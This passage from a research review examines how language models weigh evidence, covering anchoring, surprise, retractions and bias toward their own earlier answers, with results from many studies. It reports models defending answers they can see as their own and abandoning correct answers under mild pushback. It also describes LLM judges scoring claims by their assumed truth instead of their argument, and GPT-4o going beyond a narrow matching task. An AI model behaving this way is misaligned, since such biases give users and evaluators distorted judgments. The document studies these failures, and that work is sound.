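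Under expectation-driven salience, a belief changes how the model takes in a document. The direction that Minder and colleagues studied instead acts after the model has read the document, so a bias could work through it without changing how the model reads. But they tested only a choice between two answers, and the direction may not control how far a document shifts a probability. Their experiment also doesn't show whether familiarity with a fact changes the direction's setting. Comparing *u · h* for famous and obscure facts would help answer that.

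Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect whether a model relies on a document or its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context*, September 2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capitals, authors, companies and other subjects. Larger models generally relied more on memory, although the pattern varied between model families. Replacing a short false statement with a coherent passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, typically by 0.19. Changing the question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted reliance on memory by as much as 95 points (in Qwen3-14B).

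Even irrelevant text changed how often models gave the false answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one Pythia model's rate of giving the false answer rose from 29 to 93 percent. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of paragraph lowered the rate. Post-training had no consistent effect either. On average, it reduced the share of memory-based answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models. If post-training gives models a motive to defend what they know, these answers don't consistently reflect it.

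### Rating claims the model already accepts

Models' own knowledge can also affect how they judge other texts. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether answers matched a supplied reference answer. In one case, the reference answer said only that you can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o marked a matching answer wrong because the answer also recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The objection is medically sensible, but GPT-4o had been asked only to check for a match.

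Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* by having 15 models rate the persuasiveness of matched claims from 1 to 7. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" received a 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" received a 6. Neither sentence gives any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. The average gap across many such pairs was 3.4 points in the most affected model. Telling models to judge only the rhetoric didn't remove the bias on harmful claims and misinformation.

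Zahraei and colleagues examined the models' written explanations in cases where a model gave an unsupported claim at least 5 points. In 88 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the lack of evidence but still gave the high score, often because the claim was generally accepted. It invented specific studies in only 1 percent. The models seem to have scored whether the claim was true instead of how well the sentence argued for it.

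The same bias appeared in longer texts. Gemma-2-9b rated well-written essays 3.4 points lower when they reached a harmful conclusion, though the difference was only 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B. In debates between speeches with the same structure, the side arguing for the truth scored higher. Asking one OLMo model to explain its debate scores increased that advantage from 0.36 to 2.86 points. Reasoning helped models calculate with evidence they had been given, but it can evidently make this kind of judgment worse.

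Zahraei and colleagues also followed Tulu-3, an open model, through post-training. Its gap on misinformation rose from 2.44 to 3.29 points when developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then stayed near that level. Preference training probably strengthened the bias, but most of the gap existed before that stage.

True claims may be more persuasive to an informed audience, so these gaps don't by themselves show a fault. To test whether belief causes them, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him. The first copy's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the second copy's rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were about 1 to 1.7 points.

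The experiment is good evidence that beliefs learned in training change ratings. It also counts against motivated avoidance as the main explanation, because the researchers trained the model on documents without rewarding it for approving or disapproving of Anvik. The model came to favour whatever the documents had led it to expect, including an accusation of crime. The result doesn't demonstrate expectation-driven salience either, since an unsupported claim contains no evidence that could stand out, and belief seems to affect the score directly.

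### Changing only the source

What a model is told about a text's author can also change how it rates the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, *Science Advances*), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no description of the author and nine times with different descriptions, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

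When the statements had no stated source, average agreement was above 90 percent. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. On international politics, it fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 for Grok 2, but by less than 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The effect depended on the subject, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

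Distrust of Chinese authors could explain some of this, but it fits one example badly. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was "a person" and zero when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. But a statement that goes against its author's expected position is often more credible, because loyalty can't explain it. DeepSeek seems to have rated how well the statement fitted the author. Similarly, it gave a similar statement 50 percent with no author named, then zero when the statement was falsely attributed to DeepSeek itself.

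### Separating expectation from distrust

Many of the results on factual questions are consistent with models inferring how reliable a passage is. A passage that places the Washington Monument in the United Kingdom is probably corrupt, and a source that names the wrong director of a famous film is less credible. T5 relied more on what it had already learned after training on poor search results, which fits the same explanation. The best evidence for expectation-driven salience is that passages agreeing with the model's existing belief received extra weight on PopQA. But unequal trust in sources could also produce this result, since a source with an unknown record looks more reliable when it agrees with a well-founded belief.

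An experiment could separate the two by combining invented facts with sources of known reliability. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents stating that a fictional town's small classes raised test scores, and another copy on documents stating the opposite. They would then show both copies the same new reports from an archive that is right three times in four. Before doing so, they would need to use unrelated claims to check that the models take the archive's reliability into account. They should also ask for the probability that the claim is true, because the models may treat a request for an answer as a request to repeat the document.

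A copy that starts at 0.8 and uses the earlier biased weights, 1.2 for agreeing reports and 0.6 for disagreeing ones, would reach 0.94 instead of 0.92 after an agreeing report, or 0.67 instead of 0.57 after a disagreeing one. Distrust couldn't explain this bias if it remained after the model had accepted the archive's record. If salience caused the bias, it should reverse between the two copies. Patching one copy's activations for a report into the other could then show whether the bias arose during reading or later.

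## Whether surprising evidence gets more weight

Under expectation-driven salience, evidence stands out when it matches what someone expects. *Predictive processing*, a well-known theory of the brain, seems to imply the opposite. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and revises its beliefs in response to *prediction errors*, the differences between its predictions and what it senses. A study that finds what a reader expected would produce little prediction error for the reader to learn from. The commenter raised much the same objection in the discussion with Herd.

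According to the theory, how much a prediction error changes a belief depends on the size of the error and on how reliable the brain estimates the new information to be compared with its prediction. A surprising observation can hold someone's attention and still hardly change their mind.

### Two measures of surprise

The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability someone gave it beforehand. The reader who starts at 0.8 gives a favourable class-size study a probability of 0.65 and an unfavourable one 0.35. In base-2 logarithms, the surprisals are 0.62 bits and 1.51 bits respectively.

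An observation can have high surprisal and still be irrelevant to the reader's question. Suppose the study reports that exactly 1,347 pupils took part, and the reader would have given that number a one-in-a-thousand chance. Its surprisal is about 10 bits, far more than either finding's. But the number is equally unlikely whether or not small classes work, so it shouldn't change the reader's belief about them.

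Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure the change in belief instead. Their *Bayesian surprise* is a distance between the posterior and the prior, summed over the competing hypotheses:

*Bayesian surprise = sum of posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)*

The number of pupils now scores zero, the favourable study 0.08 and the unfavourable study 0.19. The unfavourable study is more surprising on this measure too, although a reader who follows Bayes' rule gives both studies the same weight in log-odds. That reader's probability still changes more after unexpected evidence, so a larger change doesn't mean that a reader overweights surprises.

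Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise with randomly coloured pixels, like the static on an untuned television. Each frame is an improbable arrangement of colours, so surprisal stays high. But viewers soon learn that the colours are random, after which new frames barely change their beliefs and Bayesian surprise falls to almost zero.

Itti and Baldi tracked the gaze of eight people watching clips of street scenes, video games and television. A program used simple features such as colour, orientation and motion to estimate how surprising each part of the screen was. Viewers directed 72 percent of their gaze shifts to places that were more surprising than average. The figure was 84 percent for shifts where all four viewers of a clip chose the same place. The program's estimate, called Bayesian surprise, also predicted gaze better than the five other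 measures they tried, including motion and a measure of visual outliers.

This is good evidence that surprise attracts the eyes, but the program modelled only low-level expectations about patches of the screen. The viewers had no claim to judge, so the experiment can't show whether they would have given a surprising argument more weight. Attention also doesn't always increase with surprise. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found that monkeys, much like people, attend most to moderately surprising events (*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*).

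### How far a surprise moves a belief

Predictive-processing theories express reliability as *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. For an estimate of a single quantity with normally distributed uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives:

*change in estimate = prediction error × evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)*

Suppose an observation with a precision of 1 falls 10 units from the expected value. It moves an estimate with a prior precision of 4 by 2 units, and one with a prior precision of 1 by 5 units. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* points out that engineers use the same weighting, called the Kalman gain, to track changing quantities from noisy measurements.

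The two measures of surprise rank the observers differently. Surprisal, in natural logarithms, is about 41 for the confident observer and 26 for the unsure one, because the confident observer thought the observation much less likely. Bayesian surprise is 8.0 for the confident observer and 12.6 for the unsure one, because the observation changed the unsure observer's belief more. If surprisal attracts attention, a confident observer may pay more attention to an observation than an unsure one does and still change their belief less.

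Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, propose that attention is the brain's way of estimating precision. In their account, attending to something means treating prediction errors from that source as reliable and giving them more weight. They support this with simulations of a task in which a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. The simulated responses resemble those of people, but a simulation can't establish that brains work this way.

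If Feldman and Friston are right, people attend to information they expect to be reliable, which may not be the information that surprises them, so confirmation bias is still possible. A confident reader who wrongly gives the observation in the example a precision of 0.25 moves by 0.6 units instead of 2. If the reader lowered the precision because the observation was unexpected, they have counted the prior twice, once in the formula and again in judging reliability. A reader makes a similar mistake if they revise their opinion of a source because of a report, then use the new opinion to weigh the same report again.

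### What people perceive and remember

Some experiments on perception suggest that people give more weight to what they expect, while others suggest that they give more weight to what surprises them. In *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*, Press, Kok and Yon review studies in which people detected expected images more easily and saw them more clearly. Expectation can even override the image, as when people see the hollow inside of a mask as an ordinary face. In other studies, people felt predictable touches less strongly than unpredictable ones, which may be why they can't tickle themselves.

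Press and colleagues suggested that both effects occur, one after the other. Perception would first favour what is likely, which helps when the senses are unreliable. If an event was surprising enough, the brain would then process it more strongly to check whether its beliefs needed revising. In one experiment they cite, expected events seemed more intense 50 milliseconds after they appeared, but by 200 milliseconds unexpected ones did.

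Press later tested the proposal with Emma Ward and Nick Simpson in *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events* (2026), and they found no late boost for surprising events. They showed people small striped patches that kept appearing in the same part of a circle, then moved the patches a quarter of the way round without warning. Participants had to detect a slight shift in the stripes, which came either 50 or 300 milliseconds after a patch appeared. After the move, they missed more shifts at both delays. They also became worse at detecting a ring in the centre of the screen, even when the experimenters moved the surrounding stimuli to the opposite side to make the surprise larger.

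Hu, Tran and Rideaux (2026), in *Faster But Less Precise*, found a different pattern using a task in which each dot's position partly predicted the next. People were faster and more accurate at judging which side an expected dot was on, but less precise at marking its exact position. The researchers also decoded the positions of expected dots less accurately from the brain's electrical activity. *Violated predictions enhance the representational fidelity of visual features in perception* had earlier found that people processed unexpected events faster and more precisely, so the effect of expectation on speed isn't settled.

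Differences between the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Someone trying to detect a faint change benefits from looking in the right place, whereas someone marking the position of a clearly visible dot can benefit from the extra processing that surprise triggers. Neither task closely resembles judging a study, where a reader can easily see that test scores fell and has plenty of time to think about why.

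Whether people remember surprising things better also depends on the memory test. Greve, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Is Power*, taught people rules about pairs of objects. People then remembered events that followed or broke the rules better than events unrelated to them. But Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, found this U-shaped pattern in only one of two tests. Their participants saw objects in fitting or unfitting scenes, such as a tennis ball or a bear on a tennis court. When asked later whether each object had been expected or surprising, participants did best with the most expected and the most surprising objects. When asked only to recognise the objects, they did better with the expected ones alone.

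Yacoby and colleagues think people used their knowledge of the scenes to retrieve the objects, since thinking of a tennis court brings a ball to mind but not a bear. This is close to the association mechanism that Herd described, in which facts that fit a belief are easier to recall. With such a mechanism, a reader could pay close attention to a surprising study while reading it and still fail to recall it when later summing up the evidence.

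### Why any preference for surprise must be learned

A transformer has no built-in rule that directs attention to surprising words. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, set out the calculation for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An attention head turns the current token into a list of numbers called a *query*, *q*, and turns that token and each earlier one into a *key*, *k*. It then scores how well they match:

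*score = (q · k) / √d*

Here *d* is the length of the lists. To get the weights, the head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If only two tokens are available and their scores are 2 and 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The formula contains no term for the probability the model assigned to a word.

An attention head could still learn to favour surprising words. At each token, the model computes probabilities for the next one, so a later layer could compare that prediction with the token that followed and mark any mismatch. A head whose queries match the mark would then attend more to surprising words. But training could equally produce heads that favour familiar names, repeated words or the beginning of the prompt. Researchers therefore have to test whether surprise increases the influence of evidence in each kind of model.

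### Surprising sentence structures

The closest tests so far concern grammar. An English speaker can say "The girl gave the boy the ball" or "The girl gave the ball to the boy". After hearing one form, people are more likely to use it in their next sentence, which psychologists call *structural priming*. The effect is usually stronger when the verb in the first sentence rarely takes that form, a pattern called the *inverse frequency effect*.

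Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, tested models including Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. They measured priming as the log-probability of a sentence after one with the same structure, minus its log-probability after one with the other structure. Priming was stronger when the first sentence had high surprisal or used its verb in a form that verb rarely takes, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. However, priming was lopsided. When the sentences had no words in common, only 26 to 38 percent of cases showed priming for both structures.

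*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) also found the inverse frequency effect in language models. It concluded that models learn from their prompts in an error-driven way, with larger errors producing larger updates. If models treat factual evidence the same way, an unexpected study should produce a larger update than an expected one, contrary to expectation-driven salience.

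But a reader who follows Bayes' rule could show the same effect. Suppose some writers prefer the "to" form, which triples their odds of using it with any verb. If other writers use that form 90 percent of the time with one verb, these writers use it 96 percent of the time, so seeing it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. If other writers use it 10 percent of the time with another verb, these writers use it 25 percent of the time, and the ratio is 2.5. The unexpected sentence is stronger evidence of the writer's preference, so it should have more effect on what the reader expects next.

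In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside Llama models. They gave a model several sentences with the same verb and structure, then recorded its internal numbers at the last sentence's verb. They averaged these recordings into a *steering vector*, which they added to the model's internal numbers while it read a new sentence with no examples before it. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onward reproduced ordinary priming.

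The vectors also contained a direction for *verb bias*, or how strongly a verb favors the "to" form. When Zhou and colleagues reversed each verb's value along this direction, the relationship between verb bias and the model's later choice of structure also reversed. When they gave every verb the same value, the relationship nearly disappeared. The direction therefore affects which structure the model chooses.

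For surprise, they defined an error:

*error = verb's preference for the "to" form − structure seen*

The error is the verb's preference for the "to" form minus the structure that appeared, which counts as 1 for the "to" form and 0 for the other. When the "to" form appears, a verb with a preference of 0.2 gives an error of −0.8, and one with a preference of 0.9 gives an error of −0.1. The vectors contained this error, and changing it shifted the model's later preferences by graded amounts, as error-driven learning predicts.

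Without any editing, however, the vectors did not produce the inverse frequency effect. Verbs that already preferred the "to" form pushed the model further toward it, when they should have had less influence. The vectors encoded how unexpected the sentences were, but adding them to a new run did not give the surprising sentences more influence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the full effect requires a change in how the model computes, which adding a single vector can't produce. They recorded only at the verb, so the missing part could also arise at a later word.

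### What surprisal and attention can reveal

Surprisal is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a statement contradicts what the model has accepted. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes no sense because she didn't eat one the first time. The models gave "apple" a higher surprisal in this story than in one where she had eaten an apple the first time, but a lower surprisal than in an equally incoherent story that had mentioned only pears until then.

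A sentence denying that Megan ate an apple made the word "apple" less surprising later on. Human readers are prone to the same illusion. Takmaz and colleagues compared models' surprisal with eye-tracking data, and for two of the models it predicted how long people looked at the word. A document that disputes a claim about small classes could similarly make the claim's wording less surprising by repeating it.

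*Attention entropy* measures how widely a head spreads its attention. In Oh and Schuler's version, it is 0 when all the weight falls on one earlier token and 1 when every earlier token gets an equal share. Takmaz and colleagues used attention entropy to find heads that behaved differently in coherent and incoherent stories. Disabling heads found in one experiment also affected the models' responses in others, which suggests that the heads serve some of the same functions in each.

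Oh and Schuler found that attention patterns in GPT-2 helped predict people's reading times even after accounting for surprisal. When people revealed a text word by word, a one-standard-deviation change in the best measure of how much attention had shifted since the previous word predicted a 6.59-millisecond difference in reading time, compared with 2.82 milliseconds for surprisal. Surprisal was the stronger predictor of how long people's eyes spent on a passage, at 3.81 milliseconds compared with 1.05 for the attention measure. These measures help predict where reading is difficult, but a sentence can be difficult to read without changing the reader's mind.

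Attention weights also don't show which evidence influenced an answer. Oh and Schuler explain that models often give high weights to special tokens, such as the one marking the start of a text, that contribute almost nothing to the prediction. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a list of numbers called the token's *value*, which is close to zero for these special tokens. If a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.6 and the marker's value has a length of 0.1, the contribution has a length of 0.06. A token from a study with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much.

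Even this corrected figure describes only one head's output, which later layers may not use or may counteract. Some heads carry remembered facts in one prompt and false ones from a document in another, which shows how much depends on the rest of the model. Measuring a study's influence on an answer therefore requires an intervention such as activation patching.

None of these experiments compares how strongly agreeing and disagreeing evidence influence a model when both are equally surprising. That comparison would help separate the effect of surprise from the effect of agreement. For a model with a prior of 0.8, the unfavourable class-size study has 0.89 bits more surprisal than the favourable one. An experimenter could equalise the surprisal by adding an irrelevant detail to the favourable study, such as which of two cities the researchers worked in, if the model gave that detail a probability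 of about 0.54. If the model gives evidence more weight just for being surprising, the detail should increase the study's influence. If it gives more weight to evidence that agrees with its prior, the favourable study should move its log-odds further than the unfavourable one, with or without the detail.

### Whether a retraction sends a model back to its evidence

A contradiction might also prompt a reader to recheck the evidence. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* by withdrawing the reason for an answer that a model had just given. In their simplest task, three candidates have scores of 7, 9 and 5. The model must choose whoever has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody does. The model is told that the candidate with 9 has priority, and it chooses that candidate. The user then withdraws the priority and repeats the question.

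The answer should stay the same, since the candidate also has the highest score. In other versions, a different candidate scores higher, so the answer should change. Park and colleagues tested ten open models on this task and on three existing sets of reasoning problems. bAbI tests keeping track of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" means that the model wrote a brief explanation after the retraction before answering again.

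| Task | Before retraction | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, reasoning | Should change, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On the priority task, the models abandoned a correct answer more than half the time, although the scores were still in the conversation. The higher figure, 93.1 percent, doesn't show that the models checked the scores properly. A model that ruled out the candidate who had lost priority and chose the better of the other two would always be right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay. If models did this about half the time and otherwise compared all three candidates, their results would look much like these. In some of the written explanations,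 the models make this mistake.

Here the models gave up an answer too readily, whereas GPT-5.1 and several others stuck too firmly to "yes" in Sadhu and colleagues' conversations. The wording may explain part of the difference. "Withdraw" followed by a candidate's name sounds like an objection to the candidate, while a new fact about an invented creature doesn't mention the model's answer. In both cases, the models were better at responding to the apparent direction of the new information than at working out what all the evidence supported.

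Asking the models to reconsider helped only a little. In five of the models, telling them to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same, while asking them more generally to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. People in the death-penalty experiments gained much more from a specific procedure than from being asked to be fair. Further training on examples of retractions produced larger gains, but mostly on the kind of problem the models had trained on.

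Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. On three of the four tasks, the models reported less need to when their answer was still correct than when it should change. On the priority task, their reports hardly differed between the two cases. A model generally can't tell which case it is in without using the remaining evidence, so either the models had already used some of it, or the retractions differed in ways that revealed the case. We therefore can't tell from these reports whether a model went back to the evidence.

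For a more direct test, the researchers stopped the last token of the prompt from using the original evidence, the model's earlier answer, or both. On the priority task, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points when the answer should have stayed the same, so the models that kept the right answer seem to have relied partly on the scores. On bAbI, blocking either source lowered accuracy by 7 to 25 points, and blocking both lowered it by 37 to 39.

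On FOLIO, blocking both changed accuracy by about a point at most. The models may still have used the evidence, because the last token could draw on it indirectly through the words of the retraction and the repeated question. Park and colleagues caution that the blocked and unblocked runs also used different software and separately generated conversations, which limits any conclusion about causes. With that caveat, the earlier answer seems to have had little effect of its own on the priority task, where blocking it changed accuracy by only about one point.

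## Numerical anchors and the model's own earlier answers

An earlier answer could influence a later one because the model treats it as its own and avoids contradicting it. It could also work like any other text in the prompt, by making the same number or letter more likely to come up again. Anchoring experiments help separate these explanations because they use numbers unrelated to the question, which a model has no reason to believe and which don't support any conclusion it might favor. If an irrelevant number moves an estimate as much as an earlier answer does, we don't need belief or motive to explain the effect.

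### How far a number pulls an estimate

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with two kinds of prompt. In one kind, the user asks how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. The model replies "Higher" or "Lower", and then has to give a number. In other runs, the same question comes with a different anchor. An index measures the strength of the pull:

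*anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)*

Suppose the median estimate is 1,000 after an anchor of 500 and 1,800 after an anchor of 2,500. The estimates differ by 800 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 800/2,000, or 0.4. A model that ignored the anchors would score 0, and people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.28, GPT-4o 0.34, Llama-3.1-8B 0.39 and Llama-3.2-1B 0.62. Five of the 11 models scored below the human range.

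The fjord number isn't entirely irrelevant, though, because someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords presumably thinks 2,500 is a sensible figure. The other kind of prompt avoids this by stating, for example, that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then asking how much a pelican weighs. Huang and colleagues found an effect on 29 percent of these questions for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for a large Qwen3 model that reasoned first. But they measured only the size of each change, so an estimate that moved away from 114 counted as much as one that moved toward it. Their results therefore show that an irrelevant sentence can change an answer, but not that the answer tends to move toward the number.

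Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured which way anchors shift models' estimates. They took 100 questions from earlier anchoring research and gave each nine possible answers. In one, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine before each question contained the low anchor, the high anchor or a string of X's of the same length in tokens. Compared with the X's, low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it in all four models. The answer options span the range between the anchors, so adding the sizes of the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index. The index is 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, both instruction-tuned.

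An anchor's effect also depends on how confident the model is. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that confident models can resist anchors even when they are wrong, and that unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A strong prior therefore makes a model less responsive to irrelevant text as well as to evidence. Comparing the effect of an anchor with that of the model's own earlier answer requires questions on which the model is equally confident.

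Huang and colleagues found that telling Llama-3.1-8B to think cautiously barely changed the share of questions on which it showed anchoring, which went from 35 to 37 percent. Giving it background knowledge raised the share to 51 percent. Having it set out a standard for its answer before answering lowered the share to 25 percent, but setting out a standard made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Where an anchor acts inside a model

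In *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on a corrupted prompt while restoring the original internal values at one token in one layer. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring. In the higher-or-lower questions, restoring the anchor, or the words "higher" and "lower", had an effect only in layers before the middle of the model, and that effect was no larger than the effect of restoring the subject of the final question. Restoring the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had little effect, so the anchor seems to have had more influence than the model's reply. They conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early layers, where a model combines tokens into meaningful units.

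The tracing does not fully support that conclusion. Once later tokens have copied information from the anchor, restoring the anchor itself can no longer change much, so an early effect at the anchor's position may only show when that copying happened. The model produces its estimate from the last token of the prompt. In the higher-or-lower questions, Huang and colleagues averaged that token with many others, which could hide a late effect at the last token.

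Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections that carry the anchor's influence. A connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. They measured the correct option's score minus the anchor option's score. They ran the control prompt, kept a chosen set of connections as they were, and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. The result shows what share of the difference in this measure between the two prompts the chosen set accounts for.

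Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for choosing connections recovered between 0.92 and 0.97 of that gap, while the matching method for choosing whole components recovered between 0.60 and 0.71. Connections have an advantage because they are a finer unit, but the difference is still evidence against the idea that a few biased attention heads produce anchoring.

Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and connections chosen with one kind of anchor recovered almost as much of the other kind's effect as connections chosen with that other kind. The model apparently uses one set of connections to process an irrelevant number, whether the number is high or low. Post-training left the important connections in roughly the same layers but changed which ones mattered most. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Owusu and colleagues recovered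 0.92 of the low-anchor effect with that version's own top 5 percent of connections, but only 0.29 with the top 5 percent from the instruction-tuned version.

Both studies used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found the effect concentrated in the earlier layers. These findings are somewhat different, because one study located the anchor's tokens and the other located the start of each connection. But in the Qwen models, the important connections started in the middle and later layers. The concentration in earlier layers may therefore be specific to Llama, and an experimenter can't use depth alone to distinguish an anchor's effect from a bias due to belief.

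The control is still useful for studying the model's answers. If a prompt reminds a model that it earlier gave small classes an 80 percent chance of helping, its next estimate may stay near 80. A comparison prompt that instead mentions an irrelevant 80, such as a form number, would show how much of this effect comes from the number alone.

### When a model can see its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing its earlier answer affects a model's final one. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the next turn, its answer either remained in the conversation or was replaced with "xx". The prompt also included advice from a fictional language model, described as right between 50 and 100 percent of the time.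 The advice gave the same answer, the opposite answer or one hidden behind "xx". The model then gave its final answer. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

Kumaran and colleagues read the model's confidence from the scores it gave to "a" and "b", which they had rescaled so that confidence matched accuracy. This let them record its initial confidence without that confidence appearing in the conversation. They then tracked its confidence in the option it had first chosen, even when it switched, and compared that with the confidence given by Bayes' rule. The table shows the average difference, where a positive number means too much confidence in the first choice.

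| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When Gemma received no advice and its first answer was hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, so asking twice didn't distort it. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, although this added no new information. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the advice disagreed with it. When the advice disagreed, Gemma switched 39 percent of the time with its first answer visible and 85 percent of the time with it hidden.

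Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, and they tested three simpler explanations. One is that the model copies its earlier answer. To test this, they gave the model an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 75 percent of the time but its own correct answer only 9 percent of the time, so it must have processed the question again. Copying may still play some part, because the model kept the wrong answer in a quarter of cases on a task it could do perfectly, although some of those cases included advice in favour of the wrong answer.

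Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there along with the model's earlier answer. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see it (17 percent of the time) than when it could not (33 percent).

Finally, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with the model changing its mind 33 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 31 percent when it was hidden.

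This is the best evidence that an earlier answer does more than act as an anchor, because the same letter was in the prompt each time and had an effect only when it was presented as the model's own answer. The result is also hard to defend as a use of evidence. Gemma gave its own answer more weight than another model's, but under Bayes' rule it should have done the reverse, because its own answer repeats information it already had, while another model's answer is a second opinion.

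Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, which may imply more of a motive than the data require. In most text, a speaker who has just given an answer stands by it, and a model trained to continue conversations could learn this habit without anything like a wish to have been right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26 percent. It also narrowed the gap between base and instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to the overconfidence.

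Some newer models don't become more confident as they build on their own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that confidence would rise over a five-turn conversation, but on open-ended questions, the confidence Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported fell from about 87 to 78 percent, and that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. Confidence on factual and technical questions started at 98 percent or higher, so it had little room to rise. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that reported confidence reflects how committed a model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

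### Too much weight for disagreement

Gemma gave far too much weight to advice that disagreed with it, whereas confirmation bias would make a model give such advice too little. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and rose 1.1 times as far as it should have after supporting advice.

Suppose the model starts with a confidence of 0.8 and the adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Opposing advice should lower the model's confidence to 0.63, but at the average ratio it falls to 0.37. Supporting advice should raise it to 0.90, and it rises to 0.91. The weight for agreeing evidence, *a*, is therefore about 1.1, and the weight for disagreeing evidence, *d*, is about 2.3. The biased reader in the class-size example had an *a* of 1.2 and a *d* of 0.6.

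The points at which Gemma switched answers show the same thing without ratios. A reader who follows Bayes' rule should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the reader's own confidence. With an adviser whose accuracy was 50 percent, no better than chance, Gemma switched more than half the time whenever its confidence was below 77 percent. It therefore treated that adviser as if it were 77 percent accurate. The threshold rose to 92 percent for an adviser with 60 percent accuracy and 96 percent for one with 70 percent.

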